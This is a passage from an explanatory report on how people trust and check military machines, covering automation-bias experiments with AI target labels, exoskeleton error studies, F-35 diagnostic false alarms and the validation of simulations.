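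*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, offers several explanations for why the labels had no effect. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust what they can see for themselves. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing one mistake. The trainees remained very confident in their own decisions, including the wrong ones, and were more confident with the blurred videos than with the clear ones.

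The trainees' accounts suggest that the labels had some influence when the videos were blurred. Trainees said that a correct label had helped in 37.7 per cent of responses to blurred videos, compared with 29.1 per cent for clear ones. They also complained more about incorrect labels when the videos were blurred. But people's reports of what influenced them are often unreliable, and the trainees' decisions showed no clear change.

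The blurred round was too small to rule out an important effect. For a stranger in military clothing with a rifle, the model's estimate of correct decisions is 90 per cent with a correct label, 87 per cent with an incorrect one and 70 per cent with none. Perhaps any label made trainees look more carefully at the object, but with 27 people the gap could also be chance. The experiment does show that adding labels to a screen is not enough to make people follow them, at least when the picture is clear and there is time to look.

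### Machines that were wrong half the time

In both the aircraft task and the Australian experiments, the AI was right about as often as it was wrong. Researchers do this to collect enough cases of wrong advice. But when there are only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing. If the Australian trainees' own judgment had been better, they might have done well to ignore the labels.

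A useful system is right much more often than the systems in these experiments, which may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 95 per cent of a detector's labels are correct, an analyst will see about 20 labels, on average, before the first wrong one, and may by then be used to accepting them. The experiments therefore probably understate how often people would follow a good system's rare mistakes.

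The Australian trainees' loss of trust after one mistake would also be harmful if the system were good, because an analyst who stops using a detector after one false alarm misses all the correct alerts that follow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the AI's reliability at 80 per cent in future experiments. It would be even better to compare groups using detectors that are right 80, 95 and 99 per cent of the time. Well-calibrated users would follow the more reliable detectors more often and still catch many of their errors.

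### Does showing the evidence help?

An officer who can see why the software recommends a target may be able to catch mistakes. For example, the system might link a house to an armed group because of three intercepted calls. An officer who can read the intercepts may notice that all three calls came from a telephone that changed hands last month, which a probability alone would not show. *Black Box Warfare* gives some support for showing such evidence. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) make a similar case in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*.

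But trust is worth building only where the system deserves it. Evidence or an explanation can have two effects that are easy to confuse. It can make people accept more of the machine's advice, or it can make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Let A_right be the share of right recommendations that officers accept, and A_wrong the share of wrong ones. A simple measure of their discrimination is

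D = A_right − A_wrong

D is 0 if officers accept right and wrong recommendations equally often, and 1 if they accept every right one and no wrong ones.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The table compares three invented displays.

| | Probability only | Persuasive explanation | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
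| Wrong recommendations accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Total accepted | 54 | 74 | 66 |
| Discrimination (D) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Officers approve the most recommendations when they see the persuasive explanation, but wrong strikes also rise from 6 to 10. The explanation makes them more willing to approve without making them better at spotting mistakes. The useful evidence increases correct approvals by the same amount and cuts wrong strikes to 2. The persuasive explanation would still rank highest in a study that recorded only total approvals.

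The Israeli study compared officers' approvals of strikes when the intelligence came from software and when it came from people, and showing more detail closed the gap. According to the abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but thoughtful officers can still approve a bad target. To test whether officers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, the researchers would need to include some they knew to be wrong and check whether officers rejected more of those after seeing the evidence.

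The gap may have closed because extra detail made officers more willing to act on the software's recommendations, less willing to act on the human analysts', or both. A commenter on Schneier's post who read the paper says that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and that the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If so, any other difference between the two experiments could also have contributed to the change. Randomly assigning people within one experiment to see the data or not would show whether the data made the difference.

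According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), the most effective designs encourage users to examine the machine's output critically and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, an officer who reads "flagged because of suspicious movement" may not check any further.

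Source data and explanations should be judged separately. An officer can check a photograph or an intercepted message against other information. An explanation written by a language model is another machine output, and it may not reflect what produced the recommendation. Highlighting the part of an image that influenced a detector falls between the two. The officer can see that the model responded to a long tube on a vehicle, but still has to work out whether the tube is a launcher or a drainpipe.

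Even genuine source data may omit something important, like the alibi missing from the police file in Davidovic's example. It would help if the system showed the officer how many items it searched, included the strongest evidence against its recommendation, and let the officer open the remaining items.

Explanations are likely to help less with plans and predictions than with identifications, which are easier to check. A War on the Rocks article argues that the more creative an AI's strategic plans are, the harder they are for commanders to understand.

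Asking analysts to identify an object themselves before seeing the software's label would encourage independent checking. An analyst who has already described a vehicle as a bus will notice if the software calls it a launcher. Requiring this step would take more time and partly defeat the purpose of a detector that tells analysts where to look. Commanders could require it for people and buildings they are about to strike, but not when analysts are searching hours of footage of empty road.

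### Units under orders to move fast

All three experiments tested individuals, but teams acting under orders carry out military targeting. An officer who trusts the software no more than its accuracy warrants may still approve its recommendations quickly if a commander has said a short check is enough. Training individuals to resist automation bias would not change that order. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm too much, and they suggest studying this with experiments on teams.

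Accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza show how hard it is to tell whether people approve a machine's targets because they trust it too much or for other reasons. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites investigative reports that human checks lasted less than a minute, and suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce many targets and tired analysts. Kahn and colleagues think that initial reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If a commander accepts a 10 per cent chance of error, an analyst who approves a target quickly may be following a bad rule rather than trusting the machine too much.

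Other sources describe a more careful process. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* says that military lawyers must approve every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. *JUSTICE* (2026) describes a "Target Room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets before a commander decides. Several reviewers may catch more errors than a single officer would, but each may also assume that someone else has checked the intelligence. None of the three experiments tested groups like this.

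Officers may not know that they are relying on a machine. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* could react to the source because the researchers told them what it was. But the NZ Herald reported that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether human analysts or software had produced the information. Leaders who cannot tell which findings came from software cannot treat those findings more warily. Labelling the source would be a simple improvement, though the Israeli study suggests that it would also make some officers less willing to approve.

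Recent operations also move at a different pace from experiments. Georgia Tech (2026) cites *The Washington Post*'s report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, although separate teams could work at the same time and prepare many targets in advance. The aircraft task had tighter deadlines, but each person classified only ten images and no lives depended on the answers. An analyst may check the first ten recommendations of a shift carefully and the three-hundredth hardly at all. The Australian videos lasted 20 seconds each, and some trainees found the pace too slow to feel urgent.

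Rank and experience could change the results in either direction. The West Point and Australian participants were mostly students. Officers with years of service may recognise more mistakes, or they may have seen a system work so often that they no longer check its advice. A separate experiment by Lushenko, of the US Army War College, found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all affected military trust in AI for strategic decisions. It measured attitudes, so it does not show how often officers would act on wrong advice.

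The number of recommendations may matter more than the share that officers accept. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers were far more sceptical of the software and approved only half of its recommendations, compared with 90 per cent of the human ones, they would still authorise 9,125 strikes a year on its advice, about a hundred times the 90 they would authorise under the human-led process.

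Shereshevsky is concerned about lawful strikes. The laws of war permit attacks on many targets but do not require them, and armies have left many alone partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. Software eases that limit even when its users don't trust it too much.

Careful officers also miss more errors when they review more recommendations. If ten of the 50 daily recommendations were wrong and officers caught nine, they would be doing about as well as the cadets did against wrong advice, but they would still approve one wrong strike a day.

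## Whether a wearer can sense an exoskeleton's errors

The wearer of a powered exoskeleton can feel what its motors do, even without knowing why the controller acts. In laboratory experiments, wearers adjusted to a missing push within the same step, and some could notice a push that came about 30 milliseconds early or late. But some wearers misjudged how hard their own muscles were working, and others did not notice a weakened part when the controller compensated for it. Wearers who do sense an error may work harder on every later step, which undoes some of the exoskeleton's help.

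### When the push does not come

A missed actuation is a step on which an exoskeleton fails to give the assistance its wearer expects. In *Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations* (2022), Wu, Baum and colleagues had 15 people walk on a treadmill in powered ankle boots (Dephy ExoBoots) and place their heels on a projected target 32 centimetres long. The boots helped on every stride for the first half-hour. Over the next 1,900 strides, they failed to assist on 32, 16 on each leg, at random intervals of 20 to 100 strides.

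The participants kept hitting the target, with no significant change in accuracy, step length or step width. On a missed step the ankle pushed down less than usual, and they made up for it by lifting the thigh further as that leg swung forward. The hip and knee were back to normal by the second stride after a miss, while the ankle took about five strides. The boots restored their torque gradually over one to three strides, which may explain part of the delay.

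The weaker push at the ankle when the motors failed suggests that the participants had been relying on the boots for part of the work and that their calf muscles did not make up the difference in time. If they had been ignoring the motors, they would have pushed off as strongly as ever.

Wu and colleagues found no difference between participants' responses to earlier and later misses and concluded that participants still trusted the exoskeleton. They inferred this from how people walked and did not ask them about trust. The experiment does show that healthy people on a level treadmill can cope with about one miss in 60 strides.

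### Controllers that missed up to one step in ten

In *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics, Task Performance, and Perception* (2023), Wu and Stirling tested more frequent errors. After 15 minutes of practice, 22 people walked twice with each of five controllers, which missed 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10 per cent of strides. Half the participants started with no errors, worked up to 10 per cent and came back down, and the others did the reverse. If a stride lasts 1.1 seconds, a 2 per cent error rate means a miss about every 55 seconds, and 10 per cent means one every 11 seconds.

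Participants lost a larger share of the assistance than the miss rate, because after each miss the boots gave only 50 per cent of their normal torque on the next stride and 80 per cent on the one after. Each miss removed 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 strides' worth of assistance. At the 10 per cent rate, 30 misses in 300 strides removed up to 17 per cent of the assistance and affected up to 90 strides.

After each trial, participants rated the boots from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

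| Strides missed | Predictability | Support for their actions | Likelihood of using the controller again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.93 | 3.98 | 3.95 |
| 2% | 3.16 | 3.64 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 2.66 | 3.43 | 2.82 |
| 7% | 2.64 | 3.57 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 2.53 | 3.33 | 2.14 |

Ratings of predictability and willingness to use the controller again both fell below the midpoint of 3 as the error rate rose from 2 to 5 per cent. Wu and Stirling suggest that designers use this range when they set minimum accuracy requirements. The range is a rough guide, because 3 on the predictability scale meant "moderately predictable", and a score slightly below that does not show that wearers rejected the controller.

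The predictability rating fell by 1.27 points between 0 and 5 per cent error, but by only another 0.13 between 5 and 10 per cent. Participants could tell that the boots had become unreliable, but rated them almost the same whether they missed one stride in 20 or one in ten. A technician could use a wearer's complaint as a sign that something is wrong, but would need a record from the device to know how often it fails.

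Stepping accuracy was worse than in the earlier experiment. Ten of the 22 people had an average error outside the acceptable range in at least one trial, and 20 became noticeably less accurate during at least one. The missed pushes were probably not the main cause, since three or four people fell outside the range in each round with the perfect controller, and three or four did with the worst one. Wu and Stirling think that some participants drifted backwards because the treadmill ran at a fixed speed. On average, participants rated their own stepping between moderately and very accurate at every error rate, so some of them probably did not realise how inaccurate they were.

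### Bracing on steps that go right

Some of these participants also changed how they walked on steps where the boots worked normally. Wu and Stirling (2024) analysed those steps in *Emergent Gait Strategies Defined by Cluster Analysis When Using Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms*, using sensors on seven muscles in each leg. They compared the readings with those from the last 60 strides of practice, when the boots had helped every time.

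Wu and Stirling looked for patterns with k-means clustering, which sorts records into groups so that each record is close to its group's average. Each record described one leg in one trial by its joint angles, muscle activity and stepping accuracy. The data fitted best into five groups. In the group they call fluent, people hit the target without much extra muscle activity. In three others, people also hit the target, but with more effort at the hip or ankle. One of these three groups used a muscle at the front of the thigh 34 per cent more while swinging the leg, and another used a calf muscle 46 per cent more while the foot was on the ground. In the fifth group, people kept their effort low but missed the centre of the target by an average of 24 centimetres.

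The extra effort makes sense as a precaution because a wearer can't tell in advance which push will fail. People walk largely by prediction, preparing their muscles for the forces they expect. Researchers call this learned expectation an internal model. If the boot sometimes fails to push, lifting the thigh a little higher on every step keeps the foot on target either way.

This precaution can cost more than the failures it guards against. Let s be the effort that a working boot saves on one step, e the share of steps it misses, and c the extra effort the wearer puts into every step. The average saving per step is

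S = (1 − e)s − c

Suppose s is 10 units and the boots miss 5 per cent of steps. A wearer who does not brace saves an average of 9.5 units per step. If bracing uses 4 units per step, the saving drops to 5.5, so the wearer loses eight times as much to bracing as to the misses. If bracing uses more than 9.5 units, the wearer would do better without the boots' help.

These numbers are invented. Wu and Stirling recorded muscle activity rather than energy use, and compared it with assisted walking rather than walking without the boots. Their results suggest that many participants lost part of the benefit, but not that anyone lost all of it. The extra effort may be partly a response to the weaker pushes after each miss, if the analysis counted those strides as normal, but that could not explain extra effort in trials with no misses.

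The order of the trials made a large difference. Of the 11 people who started with the worst controller, 10 used a less efficient gait on at least one leg in the first trial, compared with 2 of the 11 who started with the perfect one. If the starting controller had no effect, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments. When the error rate later fell to 2 per cent or zero, 10 of the 11 who had started with the worst controller kept their extra hip or ankle movement.

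This resembles the reaction of the Australian trainees who said they stopped trusting AI labels after one mistake, but a wearer may brace without consciously deciding to. Nobody knows how long the bracing habit lasts, because only the error-free trials gave participants more than five minutes without a miss. Participants also differed, and six of the 11 who started with the perfect controller kept the fluent gait on one or both legs throughout.

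Wu and Stirling recommend keeping errors below 5 to 7 per cent and letting people learn in easy conditions before they walk on rough ground. Their limit applies to missing pushes and might need to be lower for mistimed ones, which can upset a person's balance. The ankle runtime monitor may not meet even this limit, because outdoors it probably withheld help during about 10 per cent of walking and jogging. However, it may have done so in longer stretches rather than on single random steps.

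### What wearers cannot feel

*Measuring Trust for Exoskeleton Systems* (Stirling, Wu and Peng, 2024) reports that people have noticed timing errors in an ankle exoskeleton as small as 2.8 per cent of a stride, or 31 milliseconds in a stride of 1.1 seconds. The hurrying wearer in the earlier example, whose push came 11 per cent of a stride late, would probably notice. An exoskeleton is always in contact with its wearer, whereas a person supervising a separate robot may be looking elsewhere when it goes wrong.

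People are less reliable judges of their own effort. Stirling and colleagues describe an elbow exoskeleton that used electrical signals from the wearer's muscles to control its help and gave the wearer feedback about those signals. Some participants believed they had relaxed completely when their muscles were still slightly active. This happened, for instance, when they held the arm up against gravity, which normally takes a slight contraction but did not with the exoskeleton's help.

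A wearer with this illusion unknowingly sends the controller a command. The device may seem to act on its own even though it is responding correctly to the signal, and the wearer may blame the wrong part of the system. Feedback about the muscle signal can reveal the mistake only if the wearer trusts it over what they feel.

The elastic parts of an exoskeleton can also weaken without the wearer noticing. Velasco-Guillen, Bliek and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton*, tested a device whose motor moves the knee through a spring. They imitated damage by reducing the spring's pretension (how far it is stretched at rest). Ten healthy people walked slowly with the normal device for 30 seconds, paused while the pretension changed, and walked another 30 seconds.

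In half of the tests, the controller did not adjust for the change, so the knee received less torque. In the other half, it compensated by making the motor stretch the spring further. Participants compared the support with the normal device's on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "the same". The torque column is calculated from the paper's spring formula for a person of average weight using the average level of support.

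| Pretension left | Torque left without compensation | Support rating without compensation | Support rating with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 77% | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 50% | about 54% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 25% | about 31% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

Without compensation, people clearly felt the two larger faults but barely noticed the loss of about a quarter of the torque. With compensation, the ratings for the three faults did not differ significantly, and the controller hid even the largest fault quite well. Some people may still have felt a compensated fault, since a study of ten people can easily miss a small difference.

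### Good fault tolerance or a lost warning

For someone halfway down a flight of stairs, compensation is better than a sudden loss of support. Velasco-Guillen and colleagues treat the lack of noticeable change as a success, which is reasonable in a study of how well the controller maintains assistance.

However, the spring is still damaged, and compensating for it leaves the motor with less spare speed and travel. According to the same formula, a torque of about 9 newton-metres needs 2.4 degrees of deflection in the spring at full pretension and 4.9 degrees at a quarter of that pretension. The motor has to move further in the same time, and it can reach its top speed or the end of its travel. The researchers warn that this could make the torque inaccurate at faster walking speeds, or damage the device. A wearer who has felt nothing unusual might then suddenly lose support while hurrying under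 a heavy load.

Drivers may not feel a run-flat tyre lose air, so carmakers fit cars that use these tyres with a pressure warning. Exoskeletons could have a similar warning. The controller in the knee study already estimates the spring's pretension in order to compensate, so the device could show a warning light or leave a message for a mechanic when the estimate falls too low. Compensation would keep the wearer upright but remove their only sign of a fault, so they would need the warning to know that the device needs repair.

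The study does not show how well a controller would find such a fault by itself, because the researchers restarted the estimate from the expected new pretension after each change to avoid a delay. If a cable stretched during a patrol, the controller would not have that expected value and might need several strides to estimate the new pretension. The wearer might feel the fault during those strides and then feel it disappear.

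### The cost in attention

A soldier who has to monitor an exoskeleton has less attention for everything else. Bequette, Norton and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of a Powered Lower-Body Exoskeleton*, tested this with 12 members of the military on a simulated patrol. The participants carried weight over obstacles while following another person, answered radio calls and watched for lights. Each did this with the exoskeleton powered, with it unpowered, and without it. The unpowered trial helps separate the burden of wearing the frame from the effect of the motors.

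The 12 participants trained over three days with a commercially available powered knee brace. MIT News reported in 2018 that seven of them reacted more slowly to the lights with the powered brace than with no brace, and were also worse at keeping a constant distance from the person in front.

Seven of the 12 people being slower is weak evidence by itself. If the device had no effect and each person was equally likely to be faster or slower, seven or more would be slower 39 per cent of the time, and eight or more 19 per cent of the time. The evidence would be stronger if repeated measurements showed that each of the seven was clearly slower. The experiment still shows that an army should test alertness as well as strength, because a soldier who carries more but notices an ambush later may be worse off.

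Interviews with wearers of a much larger exoskeleton help to explain what takes up a wearer's attention. *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony* (Wilkenfeld, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports what eight novices and five engineers said about wearing an early prototype of the Guardian XO, a 158-kilogram whole-body machine with 18 powered joint movements. One engineer said it was hard to feel exactly what the robot was doing all the time. One novice could not tell without looking whether he was still pushing on something. Another said of the device, "you think about it all the time when you're in it".

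Other wearers found that they moved better when they stopped thinking about the machine. Telling wearers to monitor the device closely could therefore make them clumsier. It would probably be better for the exoskeleton to signal the few conditions that need attention, such as a limb still pressing against something.

### What novices learn in three sessions

Wearers may need to pay less attention to an exoskeleton as they gain experience, but it can feel easy before they use it well. *Adaptation to a Whole-Body Powered Exoskeleton* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared six novices with five experienced users of a Guardian XO prototype. After a familiarisation session, the novices moved an 11.3-kilogram sandbag between three shelves in three further sessions. The researchers kept each person's control settings fixed, so any improvement came from the person rather than from changes to the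 machine.

In the first of the three sessions, novices rated the mental demand 214 per cent higher than experienced users did. By the third, the gap was 33 per cent and no longer statistically significant. The novices' movements improved more slowly. They took up to 117 per cent longer than the experienced users in the first session and about 59 per cent longer in the third. This last gap was not statistically significant either, but with only 11 people, the study could have missed a real difference.

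The novices' hands also moved less smoothly. The researchers measured this with a jerk index, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes:

JI = ln[(T⁵ / D²) × ∫ jerk² dt]

T is the time the movement takes, D is the distance the hand travels, and the integral adds up the squared jerk over the movement. Sudden corrections raise the index. The novices' index was about 27 per cent higher than the experienced users' in the first session and 19 per cent higher in the third. Because the index is a logarithm, the difference in the underlying jerkiness was probably much larger. The novices also kept some leg muscles more active than the experienced users did, perhaps to steady themselves.

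The study suggests that an instructor should watch a trainee's movements as well as ask how the machine feels. Otherwise, the instructor might end the training too soon because the trainee finds the machine easy to use. The study does not show how many sessions an ordinary soldier would need, because its experienced users had gained at least three months' practice during the machine's development.

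### Why questionnaires and gait disagree

Researchers measure trust in exoskeletons mainly by asking wearers to rate it or by inferring it from behaviour. Because people can interpret a general question about trust in many ways, Stirling and colleagues recommend specific questions, such as whether the wearer trusts the device to activate at the right time. They also suggest recording behaviour such as muscles working against the device, extra hip lifting, where wearers look, and whether they keep using the device when they have a choice.

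Questionnaires measure trust, while muscle activity and gait are closer to measures of reliance. A wearer may trust the boots and still lift each foot a little higher out of habit, or distrust them but let them push because resisting the motor is tiring.

In the experiment with 22 people, most of those who used extra muscle effort gave no sign of it when they rated the boots' support. Two of the groups with extra effort gave ratings of 3.78 and 3.71 out of 5, slightly above the fluent group's 3.51, and only one gave a clearly lower rating, at 3.06. Wu and Stirling note that people may have called the boots supportive because they could feel them push, whether or not the push helped.

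In the knee study, participants felt the support weaken, but their ratings of confidence, security and dependability did not change significantly. For the largest uncompensated fault, these ratings were 3.6 to 4.0 out of 7, compared with 4.8 to 5.1 when the controller compensated. Trust may have fallen, but ten participants were too few to confirm it. It may also have hardly fallen, because a healthy person walking slowly on a treadmill does not need the device and risks little if it fails.

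Gait can also be a misleading sign of trust, because a wearer may lift the hip more due to tiredness, a poor fit or the effort to hit a target. Stirling and colleagues note that coordination with an exoskeleton can improve or worsen without any change in trust, so steady walking in the experiment with 15 people is only modest evidence that they still trusted the device. Researchers who used both methods with the same people over time could at least see when the results differed.

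### What the small samples can show

Small experiments can detect large effects, such as the difference the starting controller made to people's gait. They are much worse at showing that a fault is harmless or that nobody can feel it, and they cannot set a precise limit on errors. The figures of 2 to 5 per cent for ratings and 5 to 7 per cent for gait come from the same 22 people, with one type of boot and one kind of failure.

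Soldiers under heavy load might respond differently. A missed push could be more obvious to a wearer carrying 40 kilograms, or harder to notice among the jolts of rough ground. Lifting the thigh to recover would take more strength, and a tired soldier might trip instead.

Most studies that put soldiers under such loads address other questions. *Effects of a lower-body exoskeleton device on metabolic cost and gait biomechanics* (Gregorczyk, Hasselquist and colleagues, 2010) reports on nine US Army participants who carried 20, 40 and 55 kilograms on a treadmill. Relative to body weight, they used 60 per cent more oxygen with a prototype exoskeleton than without it. Schiffman, Gregorczyk and colleagues measured energy use, gait, balance and physical performance in ten enlisted men, including after eight-kilometre marches. Neither experiment was designed to measure whether soldiers noticed the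 device's errors.

An army could measure this directly by having soldiers carry their normal load over rough ground and watch for targets while the device occasionally missed or mistimed a push. The soldiers would press a button whenever they felt an error. Their score would be the share of faulty steps they reported minus the share of normal steps they reported, the same kind of score as the earlier measure of how well officers tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The army could then repeat the test at the end of a long march, when the soldiers were tired.

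## What diagnostics and simulations can vouch for

A wearer who cannot feel a weakened spring needs the exoskeleton to report it. A pilot likewise depends on the aircraft to report whether its radar works, and a commander may depend on software that simulates how a plan would turn out. None of them can easily check these assessments by looking, because any fault would be inside sealed equipment or the event has not happened yet. They have to judge an assessment by how the system produced it and how often similar ones have been right.

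### What "no fault found" means

A built-in test gives a part a known input and compares the response with the expected one. A radar, for instance, can send a weak test signal into its own receiver and report a fault if the reading falls outside set limits. Some tests run when the equipment starts, some run all the time, and a mechanic starts others by hand.

"No fault found" means that the tests that ran found nothing outside their limits at that moment. A cracked connector may fail only when it is cold or shaking. The tests may not cover the broken part, or the test circuit itself may have failed.

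A clean report is still useful evidence if the tests catch most faults. Let b be the chance that the equipment has a fault before the test, and d the share of faults that the test detects. If the test never gives a false alarm, the chance that a fault is present despite a clean report is

b(1 − d) / (1 − bd)

Suppose one aircraft in ten has a fault. If a test detects 98 per cent of faults, an aircraft with a clean report still has a 0.2 per cent chance of having one. If the test detects only 87 per cent, that chance is 1.4 per cent, or about one in 70.

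Passing a diagnostic also shows only that the tested function works. A powered boot could pass a test of whether its motor delivers the torque the controller requests, even if the controller requests it too late in the stride. Targeting software could pass all its start-up checks and still often mislabel vehicles in fog.

### The F-35's record

The F-35 fighter has one of the most ambitious diagnostic systems in military use. Its Prognostic Health Management system looks for faults on the aircraft, and ground software called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) processes the results, creates work orders for mechanics and keeps the maintenance records.

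The Pentagon's independent test office assessed both diagnostics and simulations in a report made public in redacted form (DOT&E 2024). Its reliability data describe the system as it was from December 2018 to September 2019. The Spokesman-Review gives the report's false-alarm rate.

| | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | one per hour | one per 50 hours |
| Faults detected, F-35A | 87% | 98% |
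| Faults detected, F-35B and F-35C | 98% | 98% |
| Detected faults traced to a single replaceable part | about 80% | 90% |

The F-35B and F-35C have higher measured fault-detection rates than the F-35A, but DOT&E warns that these rates may be optimistic because testers can count a missed fault only if a person notices it. F-35A pilots reported faults at a much higher rate than pilots of the other two versions. Suppose each version has 100 faults and the system detects 87 of them. If pilots report all 13 missed faults, the measured detection rate is 87 per cent. If they report only two, it is 87 out of 89, or 98 per cent.

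Of the faults confirmed as missed on the F-35A, 74 per cent were critical failures, and 81 per cent of those counted as operational mission failures. All the confirmed misses were hardware failures rather than software glitches.

Finding the faulty part is a separate problem. The system did meet a looser contract requirement to narrow a fault down to no more than three parts, but a mechanic who replaces all three may send two good ones away for repair. The test office notes that the repair site tests some removed parts and finds no fault. This does not prove that the original alarm was false, since the fault may have been in a neighbouring part or may appear only in flight.

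### How false alarms affect crews

Suppose a jet has ten real faults in 100 flying hours and the system detects nine of them. With one false alarm an hour, the crew receives 109 alerts, of which 8 per cent are true. At the required rate, the crew would receive only two false alarms, and 82 per cent of the alerts would be true.

People tend to adjust their responses to such odds. In a laboratory experiment published by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in 1995, students dealt with alarms while working on another task. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. This can be a poor strategy when people cannot tell which alarms are true. A crew that investigated a random 8 per cent of its alerts would miss about eight of the nine real faults.

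F-35 mechanics may not behave like the students, because an alert can become a work order that someone has to close. They are more likely to lose time, or to check quickly and expect to find nothing. The test office found that mechanics distrusted the information in ALIS, and 29 per cent of their survey responses reported that it had crashed or failed. One screen might show a panel as fitted while another showed it as removed. All three test squadrons kept their own records of important details outside the system. This is good evidence of mistrust, but it does not show how many true alarms anyone ignored, and false alarms were not the only cause of the mistrust.

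Before the tests began, the programme added filters to ALIS to remove alarms that experience had shown to be false. *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes the test office's explanation of why this did not solve the problem. New aircraft software and hardware tend to produce new false alarms, and the filters take time to catch up. A filter can also hide true alarms, so testers need to count how many of those it removes.

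Better information for squadron mechanics would also help. Contractors' engineers could see data showing which fault codes required action, but the mechanics could not. In this case, secrecy or poor design, rather than complexity, kept the operator from checking the machine.

The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a system called ODIN. When its test office, DOT&E, reported in 2024, squadrons were receiving the new hardware but still running the old software. DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 chapter, *F-35 Lightning II*, gives no new false-alarm rate, but it describes another gap in the records. When the aircraft's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight, and ALIS cannot log these restarts automatically. Pilots have tended to under-report them, so official reliability figures make the systems look more stable than they are.

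The share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the low readiness to software shortcomings, a lack of spare parts and corrosion, so it would be wrong to blame false alarms for the decline.

### Predicting a failure

A failure-predicting model estimates how long a part will last, so that mechanics can order a replacement before it breaks. One simple method follows a sign of wear, such as vibration, and extends the trend to the level at which the part becomes unsafe:

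remaining life = (safe limit − present level) / rate of increase

If a bearing vibrates at 2 units, the limit is 5 and the level rises by 0.01 units per flying hour, the bearing has 300 hours left. If the true rate is 0.015, it has only 200. A small error in the measured trend can therefore change the prediction a lot.

Models that predict failures need examples of failure, and a well-maintained fleet produces few. DOT&E says the F-35's predictive algorithms become more accurate as failure data and sensor readings accumulate, but that the programme had delivered few of these algorithms. The version of ALIS it describes had 16 for the aircraft and 63 for propulsion, at varying levels of maturity.

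Replacing a part before it fails also removes the evidence of whether the prediction was right. If a mechanic replaces a bearing after 250 hours because the model predicted failure at 300, nobody learns whether it would have lasted 900. The repair shop can learn some of this by measuring the wear on the parts it removes. If most of them show little wear, the model is too cautious.

### Verification and validation

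Engineers verify a simulation by checking whether the program computes what its designers intended, and separately validate it by checking whether its results match the world closely enough for the intended use.

Take a program that calculates how far a shell travels in a vacuum. For a shell fired at 45 degrees and speed v, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the range is

R = v² / g

At 300 metres per second, the answer is about 9.2 kilometres, and a program that gives that figure passes verification. A real shell would land well short of that distance because air slows it. Firing a few shells would reveal the problem, even though checking the code again would not.

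DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for comparing simulations statistically with the results of physical tests. The F-35 shows how hard this can be. In its initial operational tests, pilots flew 89 missions in the open air and 64 in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator with detailed models of the aircraft and its enemies. DOT&E explains that engineers validate the simulator by comparing the performance of its components, and of the whole, with flight-test data.

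But the simulator is most valuable where flight data do not exist. According to DOT&E, it let pilots face dense enemy defences that testers could not reproduce in the open air. Engineers can check the simulated radar against a real one, and a simulated fight between a few aircraft against a real exercise. For the largest battles, they have to assume that parts that match reality separately will also match it when combined. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly.

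A simulator's validation also stops applying when the aircraft changes. In fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 reports of deficiencies in a new version of the F-35's software, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier versions. A simulator based on the earlier software might show those functions working perfectly. DOT&E reports that the F-35 programme office and the Naval Air Warfare Center's aircraft division planned to deliver a first version of an updated simulator by the end of 2025 after limited checks. Formal approval for operational tests was to follow early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Until then, a pilot could fly the updated simulator and get convincing results without anyone having established that they were accurate.

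### Training an exoskeleton controller on a virtual person

Engineers can train an exoskeleton controller in simulation before anyone wears the device. They build a virtual body with bones, joints and muscles, and attach a virtual exoskeleton. The controller, a neural network, then learns by trial and error. It applies torques, receives a score and changes its weights to improve the score. In simple form, the score might be

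score = −(muscle effort) − w × (difference from natural movement)

where w sets how much natural movement matters. If w is too small, the controller may learn that the easiest way to save effort is to make the virtual person shuffle. Engineers often vary the body's weight, the friction and the sensor delays during training, so that the controller does not depend on one exact set of conditions. They then copy the trained network to the exoskeleton's computer, where real sensors replace the simulated ones.

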